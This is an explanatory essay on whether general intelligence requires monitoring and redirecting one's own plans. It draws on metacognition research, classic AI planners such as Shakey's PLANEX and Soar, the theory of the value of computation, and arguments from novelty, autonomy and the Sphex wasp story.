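# Whether General Intelligence Requires Monitoring and Redirecting One's Own Plans

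## What does it mean to monitor and redirect one's own plans?

Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking. It covers knowledge of how one's mind works, monitoring one's thinking as it happens, and redirecting it in response. On a hard problem, redirecting can mean admitting that an approach has failed and putting the effort elsewhere. Psychologists have studied metacognition since the early 1970s, at first in connection with memory. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have since taken up the idea, and some ask whether a machine with general intelligence would need the same ability.

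Suppose a programmer has spent three hours on a bug that makes an online shop sometimes show customers yesterday's prices. She decided early on that the cause was the cache, which stores recent results so that the program doesn't have to work them out again. She has changed the cache's settings, emptied it and changed the settings again, reloading the page after each change, but the old prices keep coming back. The fault is in a database query, so nothing she does to the cache can fix it.

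Getting out of this takes four steps:

1. She notices that progress has stopped.
2. She judges whether to persist anyway.
3. She chooses another approach, or another goal.
4. She brings to mind what the new approach needs, while keeping what the three hours taught her.

It is hard for people to notice that they are stuck on a wrong idea, because they are usually busy working on it. *Meta-Reasoning* (Ackerman and Thompson, 2017) reviews research on how people monitor their own problem solving. People rely on feelings of certainty and doubt, which are based on cues that can mislead. One robust finding is that an answer that comes to mind quickly feels right whether or not it is.

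A stall also doesn't settle what she should do next, since she might be ten minutes from the answer. Ackerman (2026), in *It's Time to Opt Out*, points out that lingering over a difficult question may help someone who is still learning a skill, while a student in a timed exam does better to spend the minutes on questions she can expect to get right. People are not obviously good at this judgement. Ackerman and Thompson report that when experimenters asked for a confidence rating every few seconds, people's standards slipped as time passed. Some eventually gave answers in which they had only 20% confidence, although they could have replied "I don't know". There is also little research on what makes a person give up, partly because many laboratory tasks do not offer that option.

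In *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, Oh and Gobet (2025) translate psychological theories of metacognition into algorithms and suggest four grounds for abandoning a task: one strategy after another has failed, the effort has exceeded an acceptable limit, another goal has become more important, or the results so far show that the goal is out of reach. They base these grounds on theory and do not test them. The programmer has fair reason to give up on the cache, given her repeated failures and the effort she has spent. But she has no reason to think the goal is out of reach, because the bug is fixable, so she should drop the approach and keep the goal.

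She can instead make a small change or a large one. She can start to suspect the database, ask a colleague, undo last week's release so that customers see correct prices while she keeps looking, or leave the bug until tomorrow and do something more useful. These all count as redirecting, which psychologists call metacognitive control, and they all depend on having alternatives. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, describe the learner as having a mental library of strategies, each with an estimate of how fast it works on each kind of material. A programmer who has only one debugging method can notice that it is failing and rightly decide to stop, but she has no other method to switch to.

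If she turns to the database, she has to recall how its tables fit together and what the query should return, and she has to stop attending to cache settings. But she should remember that the old prices came back straight after she emptied the cache, because that is her best evidence that the cache isn't causing the problem. Memory also matters for deciding when to quit. Oh and Gobet observe that the psychologist John Flavell's 1979 model of metacognition has no explicit place to store information from one round of monitoring to the next, so it cannot support even a simple rule such as "stop after repeated failures".

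### The object level and the meta level

Nelson and Narens also supplied the vocabulary that later researchers still use. They split thinking into two levels, taking the names from the mathematician David Hilbert's writing on metamathematics and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's on metalanguage. The object level is the thinking that works on the task, such as reading the code, guessing at causes and planning the next test. The meta level is the thinking that tracks and directs that work. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level up to the meta level, and control is the flow of instructions back down. An instruction can start an activity, let it continue or end it. On a telephone handset, monitoring would be listening and control would be speaking. Nelson and Narens treat monitoring as a logically separate component because control, like speaking, brings back no information.

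The meta level has a model of the object level, which tracks what the work is and how it is going, but the object level has no model of the meta level. Nelson and Narens contrast this with arrangements that lack some part of it. Two department heads who tell each other about their departments exchange information, but neither is at a higher level than the other. A time traveller who may watch history but not change it has information without control. The programmer is in the same position if she knows by eleven o'clock that she is wasting her morning but carries on.

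A meta level can also rely on inaccurate monitoring. Nelson and a colleague told students to keep studying each item until they were sure they would get it right in a coming test. The students then recalled 49% of the items. They had monitored their learning and acted on what they found, but they stopped far too early because the monitoring was wrong. Having the ability doesn't guarantee that it works well, so a claim that intelligence requires it should specify how accurate it must be.

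Monitoring resembles ordinary feedback in some ways, and Ackerman and Thompson compare it to a thermostat, which tracks the temperature in the background and can switch a furnace on or off. In their comparison, the air in the room stands for a person's thinking, whereas a real thermostat measures an actual room. It also has one target temperature and one way of reaching it. If somebody leaves a window open in January, the furnace runs all night, and the thermostat never detects that heating isn't working and that something else might.

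*Metareasoning* (Cox and Raja, 2008), a short manifesto for AI researchers, makes the difference between ordinary feedback and monitoring explicit by adding a ground level beneath the object level and the meta level. An agent acts in the world at the ground level. The object level perceives the results and chooses the next action, and that loop is ordinary feedback. The meta level runs a similar loop around the object level's reasoning. For three hours, the programmer has changed a setting, loaded the page, seen the old price and changed another setting. This is ordinary feedback, and she has treated each result as evidence about the cache. She begins monitoring when she treats the whole run of failures as evidence about her hypothesis.

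Meta levels vary in how much they do. The simplest case that Cox and Raja discuss is a planner that always has a best plan so far and only has to decide whether to carry it out or keep planning. This counts as metareasoning because the decision is about thinking, but it involves no diagnosis or change of approach, and the planner can make it without looking at the world. They also describe a more capable system, Meta-AQUA, a program from the 1990s that explained odd events in stories. It kept a trace of its own decisions, and when an explanation failed, a learning component went over the trace, worked out why the reasoning had failed and set goals for what to learn next. Meta-AQUA could therefore do a fair part of what the programmer needs to do, but all it did was understand stories. Self-monitoring is plainly not enough for general intelligence, though this doesn't settle whether general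 intelligence requires it.

### Metacognition and executive functions

Executive functions are the abilities that keep behaviour directed at a goal. They include planning, inhibition (holding back a habitual response) and cognitive flexibility (switching between tasks, rules or ways of thinking). The concept overlaps substantially with metacognition, although psychologists developed it differently, partly through tests on patients with brain injuries. *Developmental trajectories of metacognitive processing and executive function* compares the meta level with the "supervisory attentional system", which, in one model of executive function, monitors the action routines competing for control of behaviour and intervenes among them. *The Relationship between Executive Functions and Metacognition in College Students* describes a framework that treats both as cognitive self-regulation, with more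 similarities than differences.

Some evidence supports a link. One study reviewed in the college-student paper tested healthy adults with an average age of about 70 on their "feeling of knowing", the sense that one knows an answer one cannot currently recall. The accuracy of that feeling depended more on executive functions than on memory performance, fluid intelligence (the ability to reason about new problems) or processing speed. Of the executive functions, only the ability to shift between tasks predicted this accuracy. This is a correlation in one group of older people, so it cannot show whether good shifting produces good monitoring, good monitoring produces good shifting, or both decline with age for some other reason.

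The two ideas are still worth distinguishing. Someone who follows the instruction "now sort the cards by shape" uses cognitive flexibility but need not have judged her own performance. A student who is rightly unsure of an answer but leaves it unchanged is monitoring without switching. The programmer needs monitoring to see that the cache is a dead end, inhibition to keep it out of her thoughts, and flexibility to turn to the database. Anyone who lists cognitive faculties, as Google DeepMind has, must decide where to put an ability that combines all three.

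### AI systems and the two meanings of "context"

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out long step-by-step working before it answers. An AI agent is a model that runs in a loop in which it acts through tools such as a web browser or a code editor, receives the results and acts again. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, instructions and memory.

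Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness. Either part can carry out any of the four steps. For example, a harness might stop a run after fifty failed attempts, which gives the whole system a crude way of giving up even if the model would have gone on forever.

"Metacognition" has no settled meaning for such systems. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, finds that researchers often use the word for simple reflection on an answer followed by revision, sometimes in response to outside feedback. Others use it for a model's assessment of whether it knows something. The survey attributes the usage closest to the programmer's case to Fleig-Goldstein, who asks for the capacity to keep up performance by changing strategy when a task's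 constraints change and the old strategy would do worse, with observable signs of the change. Two papers can therefore both report metacognition in a language model after testing different steps of the four.

"Context" is another confusing word. A task context is the goal, rules and relevant facts that a mind holds active while it works on one thing. Cox and Raja's "problem solving context" is a close equivalent that includes an agent's current goals, available actions, past and present performance, and the resources it has used. They treat replacing one context with another as a meta-level decision. A context window, by contrast, is the text that a language model can read at one time, including its own earlier output.

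Suppose an AI agent takes over the programmer's bug. After it gives up on the cache, its context window may still be full of fifty pages of notes about the cache, although the task context should by now be the database. The harness may instead delete those notes to make room, and then the agent loses the finding that emptying the cache made no difference. A larger window helps the agent keep that finding but doesn't by itself remove the notes it no longer needs.

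### What "general intelligence" and "requires" can mean

In psychology, general intelligence is usually a statistical notion. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and the general factor, or *g*, is what the scores have in common. It describes how people differ from one another. In discussions of AI, general intelligence more often means the ability to handle a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with roughly the breadth and level of human cognitive ability, though definitions differ. The two notions require different evidence. If people with high *g* also turned out to be good at dropping failed plans, that would describe variation among humans but would not show that a machine needs the skill to be broadly competent.

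The word "requires" is even more ambiguous. Liu and colleagues open their survey by calling metacognition "a foundational component of intelligence", which could mean three things.

The claim that general intelligence requires monitoring and redirecting one's own plans could be true by definition. This ability would then be part of what people mean by general intelligence, and a system without it wouldn't qualify, whatever else it could do. Cox and Raja come close to this view when they write that "a truly intelligent agent will have some conception of self". No experiment could refute such a claim, so the argument has to be about whether the definition is a good one.

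The claim could be true of any agent with limited time and computation. An agent without limits could compare every possible plan before acting. It would still change its actions when something unexpected happened, but it would never have to decide that a line of thought was not worth pursuing, because it could pursue them all. Real agents face problems too large to search completely, and Cox and Raja trace much of the research on metareasoning to that fact. In this sense, "requires" means that an agent's limits make monitoring and redirecting its plans necessary. Defending that claim would take an argument that covers every possible design, including designs nobody has built.

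The requirement could also hold in practice, for systems built by present methods. Perhaps language models and the agents made from them cannot reach human breadth unless they learn to catch and correct their own failing plans, even if a very different machine could reach it without doing so. This is an empirical claim, and a new training method could make it false.

The practical claim would be false if an AI agent built by present methods did months of varied work at a human level without ever assessing its own progress. The claim about limited agents would also be false, since every real machine has limits. Such an agent would not refute the definition, because anyone who held to it could decline to call the agent intelligent.

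## How can a machine decide when to abandon a plan?

In the early 1970s, researchers gave a limited form of this ability to Shakey, a wheeled robot that could find routes and rearrange simple objects. *Shakey The Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) collects the technical reports of the project, which ran at the Stanford Research Institute from 1966 to 1972. One program, STRIPS, made Shakey's plans and another, PLANEX, carried them out.

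STRIPS describes each action by listing what must be true before the robot can do it and what it will change. To go into the next room, for example, the robot needs an open door. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) explains how PLANEX uses these descriptions to work out what the rest of a plan depends on. PLANEX starts at the end of the plan, where the goal must be true. Before the last action, that action's requirements must be true, along with any part of the goal that the action won't bring about. PLANEX works back like this to the first action, producing a list of conditions for each point in the plan.

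PLANEX tests these lists after every action, beginning with the one for the finished task:

1. If that list holds, the task is complete and the robot stops.
2. If it doesn't, PLANEX works backwards until it finds a list that holds, and the robot carries out the action that follows that point in the plan.
3. If none of the lists holds, PLANEX calls STRIPS for a new plan.

Fikes describes an imagined run in which Shakey has to push three boxes together. Its model of the world is wrong in three ways: the first two boxes are already side by side, an unknown box stands in the way, and a door the model records as open is shut. Shakey sets off for the first box and bumps into the unknown one, which it photographs and adds to the model. The conditions for going to the first box still hold, so it tries again by another route. It finds nothing where the first box should be, takes another picture and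 corrects the model. PLANEX now finds that the first two boxes are together, so Shakey skips the step of pushing them together and leaves for the third, but the shut door stops it. No list of conditions holds any more, so STRIPS finds a longer route through two other doors. Once the third box is in the right room, Shakey returns to the original plan for the final push.

In *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) point out that many of these difficulties would disappear if the robot made a new plan after every step, but they judged that this would take too much computation. PLANEX needs less because it checks only whether the existing plan can still work and doesn't look for a better one.

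PLANEX also does not track how often an action has failed. Shakey's second attempt to reach the first box went better only because the collision had added an obstacle to its model. If an action kept failing and left the model unchanged, PLANEX would keep repeating it. The programmer with the pricing bug is in much the same position, because she can change a cache setting as easily at noon as at nine.

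Soar, a program that John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom developed in the 1980s as a general design for a mind, redirects its effort when its rules don't determine its next step. The rules propose steps and assign preferences among them. If the preferences pick out one step, Soar takes it. If several steps tie, or the rules propose none, Soar reaches an impasse and automatically sets a subgoal of resolving it. To break a tie, for instance, it can try each option on an internal copy of the problem and compare the results. It then stores what it learned as a new rule, so that it doesn't reach the same impasse again. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) counts this as meta-level control.

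A plan can be failing without reaching an impasse, though. The programmer never reaches an impasse because she always has another cache setting to try. A Soar program would need a rule against trying another setting after many failures, and either a person would have to write that rule or Soar would have to learn it.

### Why plans should be stable

A machine could avoid getting stuck by reconsidering its plan at every step, but the philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that agents with limited time for thinking can't do this. A plan saves thought only if the agent mostly leaves it alone. A settled plan also lets the agent and other people make plans that depend on it. If the programmer has promised to fix the bug by the afternoon, a colleague can schedule the new release for the evening. The drawback is that the programmer will sometimes keep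 to a plan she would have rejected if she had reconsidered it.

In *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, Cohen and Levesque (1990) turned Bratman's account of intention into a formal logic for artificial agents, built around three roles he gave to intentions. An intention sets the agent the problem of how to achieve it, rules out conflicting intentions, and leads the agent to track whether its attempts are succeeding. Monitoring is therefore part of intending something, and Bratman wasn't defending stubbornness.

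In their logic, an agent can drop a goal when it believes that it has achieved the goal, that the goal is impossible, or that the original reason for it no longer holds. These conditions are too strict for deciding between approaches. A programmer who gives the cache theory a 1% chance doesn't believe it is impossible, so she would have to keep pursuing it. The conditions also leave out repeated failure and excessive effort, two of the grounds for quitting that Oh and Gobet list.

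In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), Kinny and Georgeff tested how an agent's commitment to its plans affects its performance. They used a simplified form of Tileworld, a simulated grid that Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette had introduced in 1990. Holes worth different numbers of points appear on the grid and later vanish, and an agent collects the points by reaching a hole before it vanishes. The grid keeps changing while the agent plans. A bold agent carries out its whole plan before reconsidering, whereas a cautious agent reconsiders at every opportunity. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent's speed and measured the share of the available points that each agent collected.

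Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents wasted time reconsidering plans that were still good. When the world changed fast, cautious agents did better, because bold agents kept heading for holes that had vanished and ignored new ones nearby. This fits the hypothesis in *Introducing the Tileworld* that the right strategy for controlling one's own deliberation depends largely on the environment.

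The experiment used a toy world with one kind of task, where plans failed because the world changed. The programmer's plan was wrong from the start, so how readily she should reconsider depends on how often a fresh look would overturn her first guess. If her first guesses about bugs are usually right, she can be bold, and if she drops them too readily she will do badly, as cautious agents do in a slowly changing world and as language models do when they switch approaches too often.

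### The value of computation

Ideally, an agent would reconsider only when doing so would change its plan. It can't be sure of that in advance, but it can estimate whether the thinking is likely to pay. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a theory of how to do this, which they set out in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). They treat a piece of thinking as an action with a cost, and give it a value:

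*Value of computation = expected value of the best action after thinking − value of the best action now − cost of thinking*

The agent should keep thinking as long as more thinking has positive value, and then act. *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance* (Ji, Grossmann and Karimi, 2026) connects this theory to methods now used in generative AI, such as looking up more evidence or declining to answer when a model is uncertain.

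Under this formula, thinking can have positive value only if it might change what the agent does. If the programmer is going to look at the database next whatever the cache logs contain, reading the logs has negative value, however much she would learn. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this point. When decisions are scored by a measure called log loss, the computation that yields the most information also improves the next decision the most, but this doesn't hold in general.

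A machine can easily stop thinking too early if it values each computation separately. Suppose the programmer could check whether the database holds the new prices and whether the query returns them, and only the two results together would make her drop the cache theory. If she values each check on its own, both look worthless and she does neither. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) shows that a rule that looks only one computation ahead tends to stop too early for this reason. It also proves that whenever a machine following this rule would keep thinking, the best possible policy would too. A machine can therefore rely on the rule to decide when to continue, but not when to stop.

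*Learning to select computations* (2017) gives the full definition, which assumes that the agent keeps thinking in the best possible way after the first step and subtracts a penalty for all that thinking. This definition handles the programmer's two checks but is much harder to calculate.

Hay and colleagues also find a limit on how much thinking is worthwhile. If every computation carries the same penalty, the best policy performs, on average, at most as many computations as the value of perfect information divided by that penalty. Suppose that knowing the cause of the bug for certain would save the programmer four hours, and each check takes ten minutes. The best policy then makes no more than 24 checks on average.

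An agent can use more computation on a decision than the decision is worth, even when it follows the best policy for when to stop. In one example, an agent chooses between an option that succeeds half the time and another that succeeds either a third or two thirds of the time. It can simulate the second option to find out which. If each simulation takes little enough computation, the best policy is to continue whenever successes and failures are nearly equal, and they can stay nearly equal for a very long time. Each extra simulation is still expected to be worthwhile when the agent runs it, because the computation already used can't be recovered.

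This conflicts with Oh and Gobet's suggestion that excessive effort is a reason to quit. The three hours the programmer has already spent matter only as evidence about how long the rest will take, or because they leave her less time for something else.

The formula also subtracts a penalty for time spent, separately from the value of the result. *Rational Deployment of CSP Heuristics* (2011) notes that this separation is possible only under certain assumptions. A firm deadline can violate these assumptions, because an extra hour may matter little on Monday but ruin the project on Friday.

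### A worked example

Suppose method A solves a problem in one hour with probability 1/2 and otherwise never solves it. Method B always solves it in ten hours. Nobody can tell in advance whether A will work.

| Policy | Average time | Working |
|---|---|---|
| Never abandon A | Infinite | Half of all runs never end |
| Use B from the start | 10 hours | B always takes 10 hours |
| Switch to B after 1 hour | 6 hours | ½ × 1 + ½ × (1 + 10) |
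| Restart A every hour, with independent attempts | 2 hours | Two attempts on average, at 1 hour each |
| Restart A every hour, when the failure has a lasting cause | Infinite | Half of all problems never get solved |

An agent needs only a clock to cut its average time from infinite to six hours, or to two. It doesn't have to judge how the work is going, because any attempt still running after an hour has failed.

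If a perfectly reliable warning sign appears 15 minutes into any attempt at A that is going to fail, an agent that switches to B at the warning averages ½ × 1 + ½ × (0.25 + 10) = 5.625 hours. If the agent restarts A instead, and attempts are independent, its average time T satisfies T = ½ × 1 + ½ × (0.25 + T), which gives 1.25 hours. Monitoring therefore saves an average of 22.5 minutes for the agent that switches to B and 45 minutes for the one that restarts A.

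These savings assume that looking for the sign takes no time. Each look has an even chance of saving 45 minutes, so it saves an average of 22.5 minutes under either policy. The restarting agent saves twice as much overall because it makes two attempts on average. If a look takes longer than 22.5 minutes, the agent does better to ignore the sign and decide by elapsed time.

The sign also makes it worth trying plans that are less likely to work. Without it, trying A before B is worthwhile only if A has more than a 10% chance of working, because a failed attempt wastes an hour. The sign cuts that loss to 15 minutes, so a chance of about 3% is enough.

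How reliable the sign has to be depends on what the agent does after abandoning an attempt. Suppose the sign appears in every attempt that would fail and in some that would succeed. If the alternative is ten hours of B, the agent can tolerate false alarms in only about 8% of good attempts before it would do better to wait out the hour. If it can restart A, it can tolerate them in up to 60%, because abandoning a good attempt then loses little time. A monitor with a false-alarm rate between these limits would help an agent that can restart A but harm one that has to switch to B.

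Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman studied restarts in *Optimal Speedup of Las Vegas Algorithms* (1993). A Las Vegas algorithm makes random choices and always gives a correct answer when it finishes, but its running time varies from one run to the next. If the distribution of running times is known, the best policy is to restart every run after the same fixed time. If it isn't known, a schedule of runs with lengths 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 and so on is slower than the best policy by at most roughly a logarithmic factor. In both cases the machine abandons a run when its allotted time is up, without monitoring its progress, and keeps nothing from it for the next run.

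Restarts work because each run makes fresh random choices. Restarting would not help the programmer, because her failures have a lasting cause. She may not know this, but the failures are evidence of it. Suppose she starts with two equally likely explanations. In the first, each attempt has an independent, even chance of success. In the second, a single lasting fact decides whether A can work at all, and there is an even chance that it can. After one failure the two explanations are still equally likely. The probability of the first falls to 1/3 after two failures and 1/5 after three. A fourth attempt would then take one hour and have a 1 in 10 chance of saving her ten. The expected saving only equals the hour spent, so she may as well switch to B after the third failure.

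To decide this, she has to remember her failures and use them to judge whether the method can work, which is monitoring in Cox and Raja's sense. But a designer who knew all these probabilities beforehand could calculate the rule "try A three times, then use B" for her, and she would only need to count her attempts.

### The regress problem

Deciding whether to reconsider also takes time, so an agent could ask whether that decision is worth making, then whether that question is worth asking, and so on. Thorstad (2022) illustrates this regress in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* with the example of saving for retirement. A person has to decide how much to save, but can also choose how to decide, such as by copying a friend or building a spreadsheet, and how to choose between those methods. Each new level seems to improve the description of the problem in the same way as the one before,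 so there is no obvious place to stop. AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, avoids the regress because thinking takes it no time.

Some theorists accept the endless series of levels of deliberation and try to show that it converges. One way is to prove that the levels approach a complete problem that already includes every possible kind of deliberation. Another is to find a level above which further deliberation always leads to the same action. Thorstad doubts that these results describe agents with limited minds, because each level takes much more thought than the last while the benefits soon shrink. He also cites a proof that, in one such model, a solution exists only if deliberation leads to the same action whatever the state of the world, which would mean the agent ignores its evidence.

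Russell replies by changing what counts as a solution. In *Defining Intelligence* (2017), he notes that a machine with finite speed and memory can run only a finite number of programs. One of these, or a small group of equivalent ones, does best in the environments the machine will face, and he calls it the bounded optimal program. The machine runs this program and doesn't have to decide how much to think about its own thinking unless the program includes that step. The program might contain an elaborate monitor or the rule "restart after an hour". Finding it can be very hard, but someone can do that before the machine faces its first problem.

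A reply that takes less computation is to estimate the value of thinking only roughly. Tolpin and Shimony (2010), in *Rational Value of Information Estimation for Measurement Selection*, studied programs that choose which measurements to make before they act. Calculating exactly what each measurement would be worth can use up much of the computing time that good choices are supposed to save. They found that cruder estimates reduced the computation significantly, with little loss in the quality of the final decisions. A machine can therefore benefit from one level of monitoring without perfecting it or adding more levels above it, though this doesn't answer the philosophical question of where rational deliberation should end.

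Thorstad himself proposes judging each level separately. Taking the first acceptable hotel room can be a sensible way to choose, even if the traveller sometimes ends up with a room they had good reason to reject. Likewise, the programmer may have been reasonable to spend an hour on the cache theory before reconsidering, even though it was wrong.

So in practice the regress can end in a rule that the agent follows without deliberating. But such a rule suits some environments better than others. A programmer who has learned on small websites to drop any idea that hasn't worked after an hour may give up too soon on a large system where each test takes 40 minutes. She can adjust if she notices that the rule is working badly, but then she has to monitor the rule as well as the work.

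## Must a general intelligence be able to do this?

A fixed rule for giving up on a plan works only in surroundings that suit it, and a general intelligence has to cope with many kinds of surroundings. This makes it plausible that such an intelligence must monitor and redirect its own plans. Writers on AI and the mind have given several arguments that support this view, but some designs seem to do without the ability.

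In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They examined more than 70 other definitions, according to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026). Their own definition covers what an agent achieves and leaves open how it works inside, so by this standard an intelligent agent needs to monitor its plans only if it can't do well otherwise.

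### The argument from novelty

Legg and Hutter compare the chess champion Garry Kasparov with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. If somebody changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people had reworked it. In a shorter paper, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, they describe intelligence as the ability to deal with possibilities that "cannot be wholly anticipated". This suggests an argument:

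1. A general intelligence must achieve goals in surroundings that neither it nor its designers foresaw.
2. In such surroundings no plan is certain to work, however carefully the agent chose it.
3. An agent whose plan isn't working will reach its goal only if it detects the failure and changes the plan.
4. A general intelligence must therefore be able to monitor and redirect its plans.

In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, an essay on the dangers of advanced AI, Thane Ruthenis gives a reason to expect surprises everywhere. Any real agent is part of the world, so the world is too large to fit in its mind. The agent has to rely on simplified models, and it can't know in advance what it will have to model next. The programmer's picture of her online shop was one such model, and it didn't include the faulty database query.

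An agent can change what it does without judging its own work, which is a problem for the argument. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. With fair coins, the best guess is one, which is right half the time. If each coin instead lands heads 90% of the time, two heads come up in 81% of rounds, and a player that counts the results and guesses the most common one will soon switch its guess from one to two. The player adapts to something it didn't expect without judging that its strategy is failing. In Cox and Raja's terms, it uses only ordinary feedback.

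So the argument shows that a general intelligence must learn from results. To show that it must also monitor its own plans, we have to assume that it can consider only a few explanations at a time. The coin player has only three guesses to compare, but the programmer can't compare every possible cause of the wrong prices, so she works within one theory. An agent in her position needs some way to notice that the right answer may not be among the options it is considering. The argument is therefore much stronger for agents with limited time and computation than for agents in general.

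Some failures also come without warning. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. A player who says yes gets the note, so a sensible player keeps saying yes, but the man will shoot anyone who says yes in the thirteenth round. Monitoring during the first twelve rounds would not help. Legg and Hutter conclude that a choice is intelligent if it is likely to succeed given what the agent knows, even if it ends badly. The argument from novelty therefore applies only to failures that an agent can see and survive, which are common in ordinary work.

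### The argument from autonomy

In *autonomy the missing agi ingredient*, an essay from the time of the language model GPT-3, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist lists abilities they would expect any AGI to have and calls them "autonomy". An AGI should be able to run for months or years, remember relevant experiences from long ago, and revise old beliefs when new evidence arrives. If it learns that a war has ended, it should act accordingly in everything it does. It should keep its main goals when it moves into a different-looking room, and keep track of the wider world while it works on one task. An AGI playing a video game might get distracted, as people do, but it should have some mechanism that, at least some of the time, stops the game when its larger goals require something else.

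This is a more modest claim than the title suggests. The essay presents the list as expectations and doesn't try to prove that an AGI needs each item. Its author isn't sure how closely the items are related, and says that convincing readers isn't the main goal. The essay also doesn't treat the lack of autonomy in the models of the time as a defect, since nobody had trained them for it. The video game example is about leaving a task because something else matters more, which is one of Oh and Gobet's four grounds for quitting. No item on the list is directly about dropping a method because it isn't working.

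The argument for necessity that one can build from the essay runs as follows:

1. An AGI pursues goals that last much longer than any single task.
2. While it works on one task, events will sometimes make another task more important to those goals.
3. An agent that can't notice this and switch will often fail at its larger goals.
4. An AGI must therefore be able to keep track of more than its current task, and to stop that task when necessary.

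One reader of the essay replied that the hard part is building a truly intelligent system, and that adding autonomy is then "a trivial and obvious modification". The reader gave the example of a chatbot that can't correctly say what day it is because its knowledge stopped changing when its training ended. A programmer can easily supply the date. On this view, an intelligence is complete without autonomy, and engineers can add autonomy afterward.

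The example is an easy case, though, because a program can look up the date without judging anything. A timer can also end a video game after an hour, but deciding whether this is a bad moment to stop, or whether news that has just arrived matters more than the game, requires understanding both the game and the news. If the system already has that understanding, the modification may indeed be small. The objection then implies that an intelligent system would have most of what it needs for the ability, but not that it could do without the ability.

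Another reader suggested that having goals is separable from staying coherent over time. A language model with a better memory might write a coherent novel without becoming any more of an agent. This challenges the premise that an AGI has lasting goals of its own, since it might only carry out the tasks it receives. It would then have no larger goals to interrupt its work for. But if it found in chapter twelve that the plot couldn't be resolved, it would still have to change its plan for the book. The argument from autonomy therefore supports the need to switch between tasks only for an AGI with lasting goals, and the need to abandon failing methods requires a separate argument.

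### The argument from choosing among strategies

In their 2026 opinion article *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues start from problems that calculation can't settle. They call a problem intractable if, for example, it involves values that can't be put on one scale, outcomes nobody can list, a process that keeps changing, or a calculation too large to carry out. People handle such problems with many strategies, including rules of thumb, stories about how events might unfold, and formal procedures such as medical risk scores. These strategies can conflict, just as "look before you leap" conflicts with "he who hesitates is lost".

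Their argument, with one premise added to connect it to general intelligence, is this:

1. Intractable problems call for many object-level strategies, because none of them works everywhere.
2. These strategies need the right information, often conflict, and sometimes break down.
3. Something must therefore find the information, choose between strategies and check whether the results make sense, and this is metacognition.
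4. A general intelligence must be able to handle intractable problems. (This is the added premise.)
5. A general intelligence must therefore have metacognition.

Johnson and colleagues describe metacognitive strategies as necessary for choosing among object-level solutions, but their conclusion is about wisdom. Extending it to general intelligence requires the premise that a general intelligence must deal with intractable problems. That premise is reasonable if "general" means as broad as human intelligence, because people deal with such problems whenever they raise children or run a business.

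Johnson and colleagues give the example of Daphne, a world-class cardiologist. She recognises that she doesn't understand a patient's symptoms, so her usual methods don't fit. She asks a junior colleague who knows the patient's history better, considers whether this patient is unusual enough to make the colleague's expertise less relevant, and accepts his view. She goes through much the same steps as the programmer should. But a good deal of what Johnson and colleagues call metacognition happens before any plan has failed. A doctor who always chose the right strategy at the start would rarely need to abandon one.

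Their own article provides grounds for an objection. Developers usually train AI systems by rewarding good outputs, whatever reasoning produced them. Johnson and colleagues expect that such a system would often emulate a wise person's decisions without being metacognitively wise itself. If it can do that reliably, it can succeed at intractable problems without metacognition, and it lacks nothing by Legg and Hutter's standard. Johnson and colleagues would reply that the process matters too, because an output can please a human judge for the wrong reasons. That is a good reason to doubt that an imitation would work in unfamiliar cases, but it doesn't show that one couldn't.

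They also observe that human metacognition serves largely to save scarce mental resources, so an AI with far more computing power might face a very different problem. It could run twenty strategies where a person has time for one. But it would still have to choose among the twenty answers, and more computing power wouldn't settle how to weigh a patient's comfort against an extra month of life. The choice might, however, take the form of a fixed rule for combining the answers.

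### The wasp that repeats itself

A well-known story about a digger wasp seems to show what happens to a creature that can't monitor and redirect its own plans. In the version that the engineer Dean Wooldridge published in 1963, a *Sphex* wasp brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow as food for her young. She leaves it at the entrance, goes in to inspect the burrow, comes out and drags the cricket inside. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in to inspect the burrow again. Wooldridge wrote that this once happened forty times, and that the wasp never thinks of pulling the cricket straight in.

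The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mechanical behaviour that only seems intelligent. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the story for decades, and asked whether people might be sphexish in less obvious ways. His concern was with free will, but the story also suggests an argument about intelligence:

1. The wasp repeats her routine for as long as someone keeps moving the cricket.
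2. She does so because she can't notice that she is repeating herself to no effect.
3. A creature that can't notice this isn't really intelligent, however clever its routine looks.
4. Real intelligence therefore requires noticing when one's actions are getting nowhere.

The wasps don't reliably behave this way. *The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported the forty repetitions in 1879. Fabre also tested a second colony of the same species, whose wasps dragged the cricket straight in after two or three trials. George and Elizabeth Peckham repeated the test with an American species around 1900. Their wasp stopped making the extra check after they had moved its prey four times on one day, four on the next and seven on the last.

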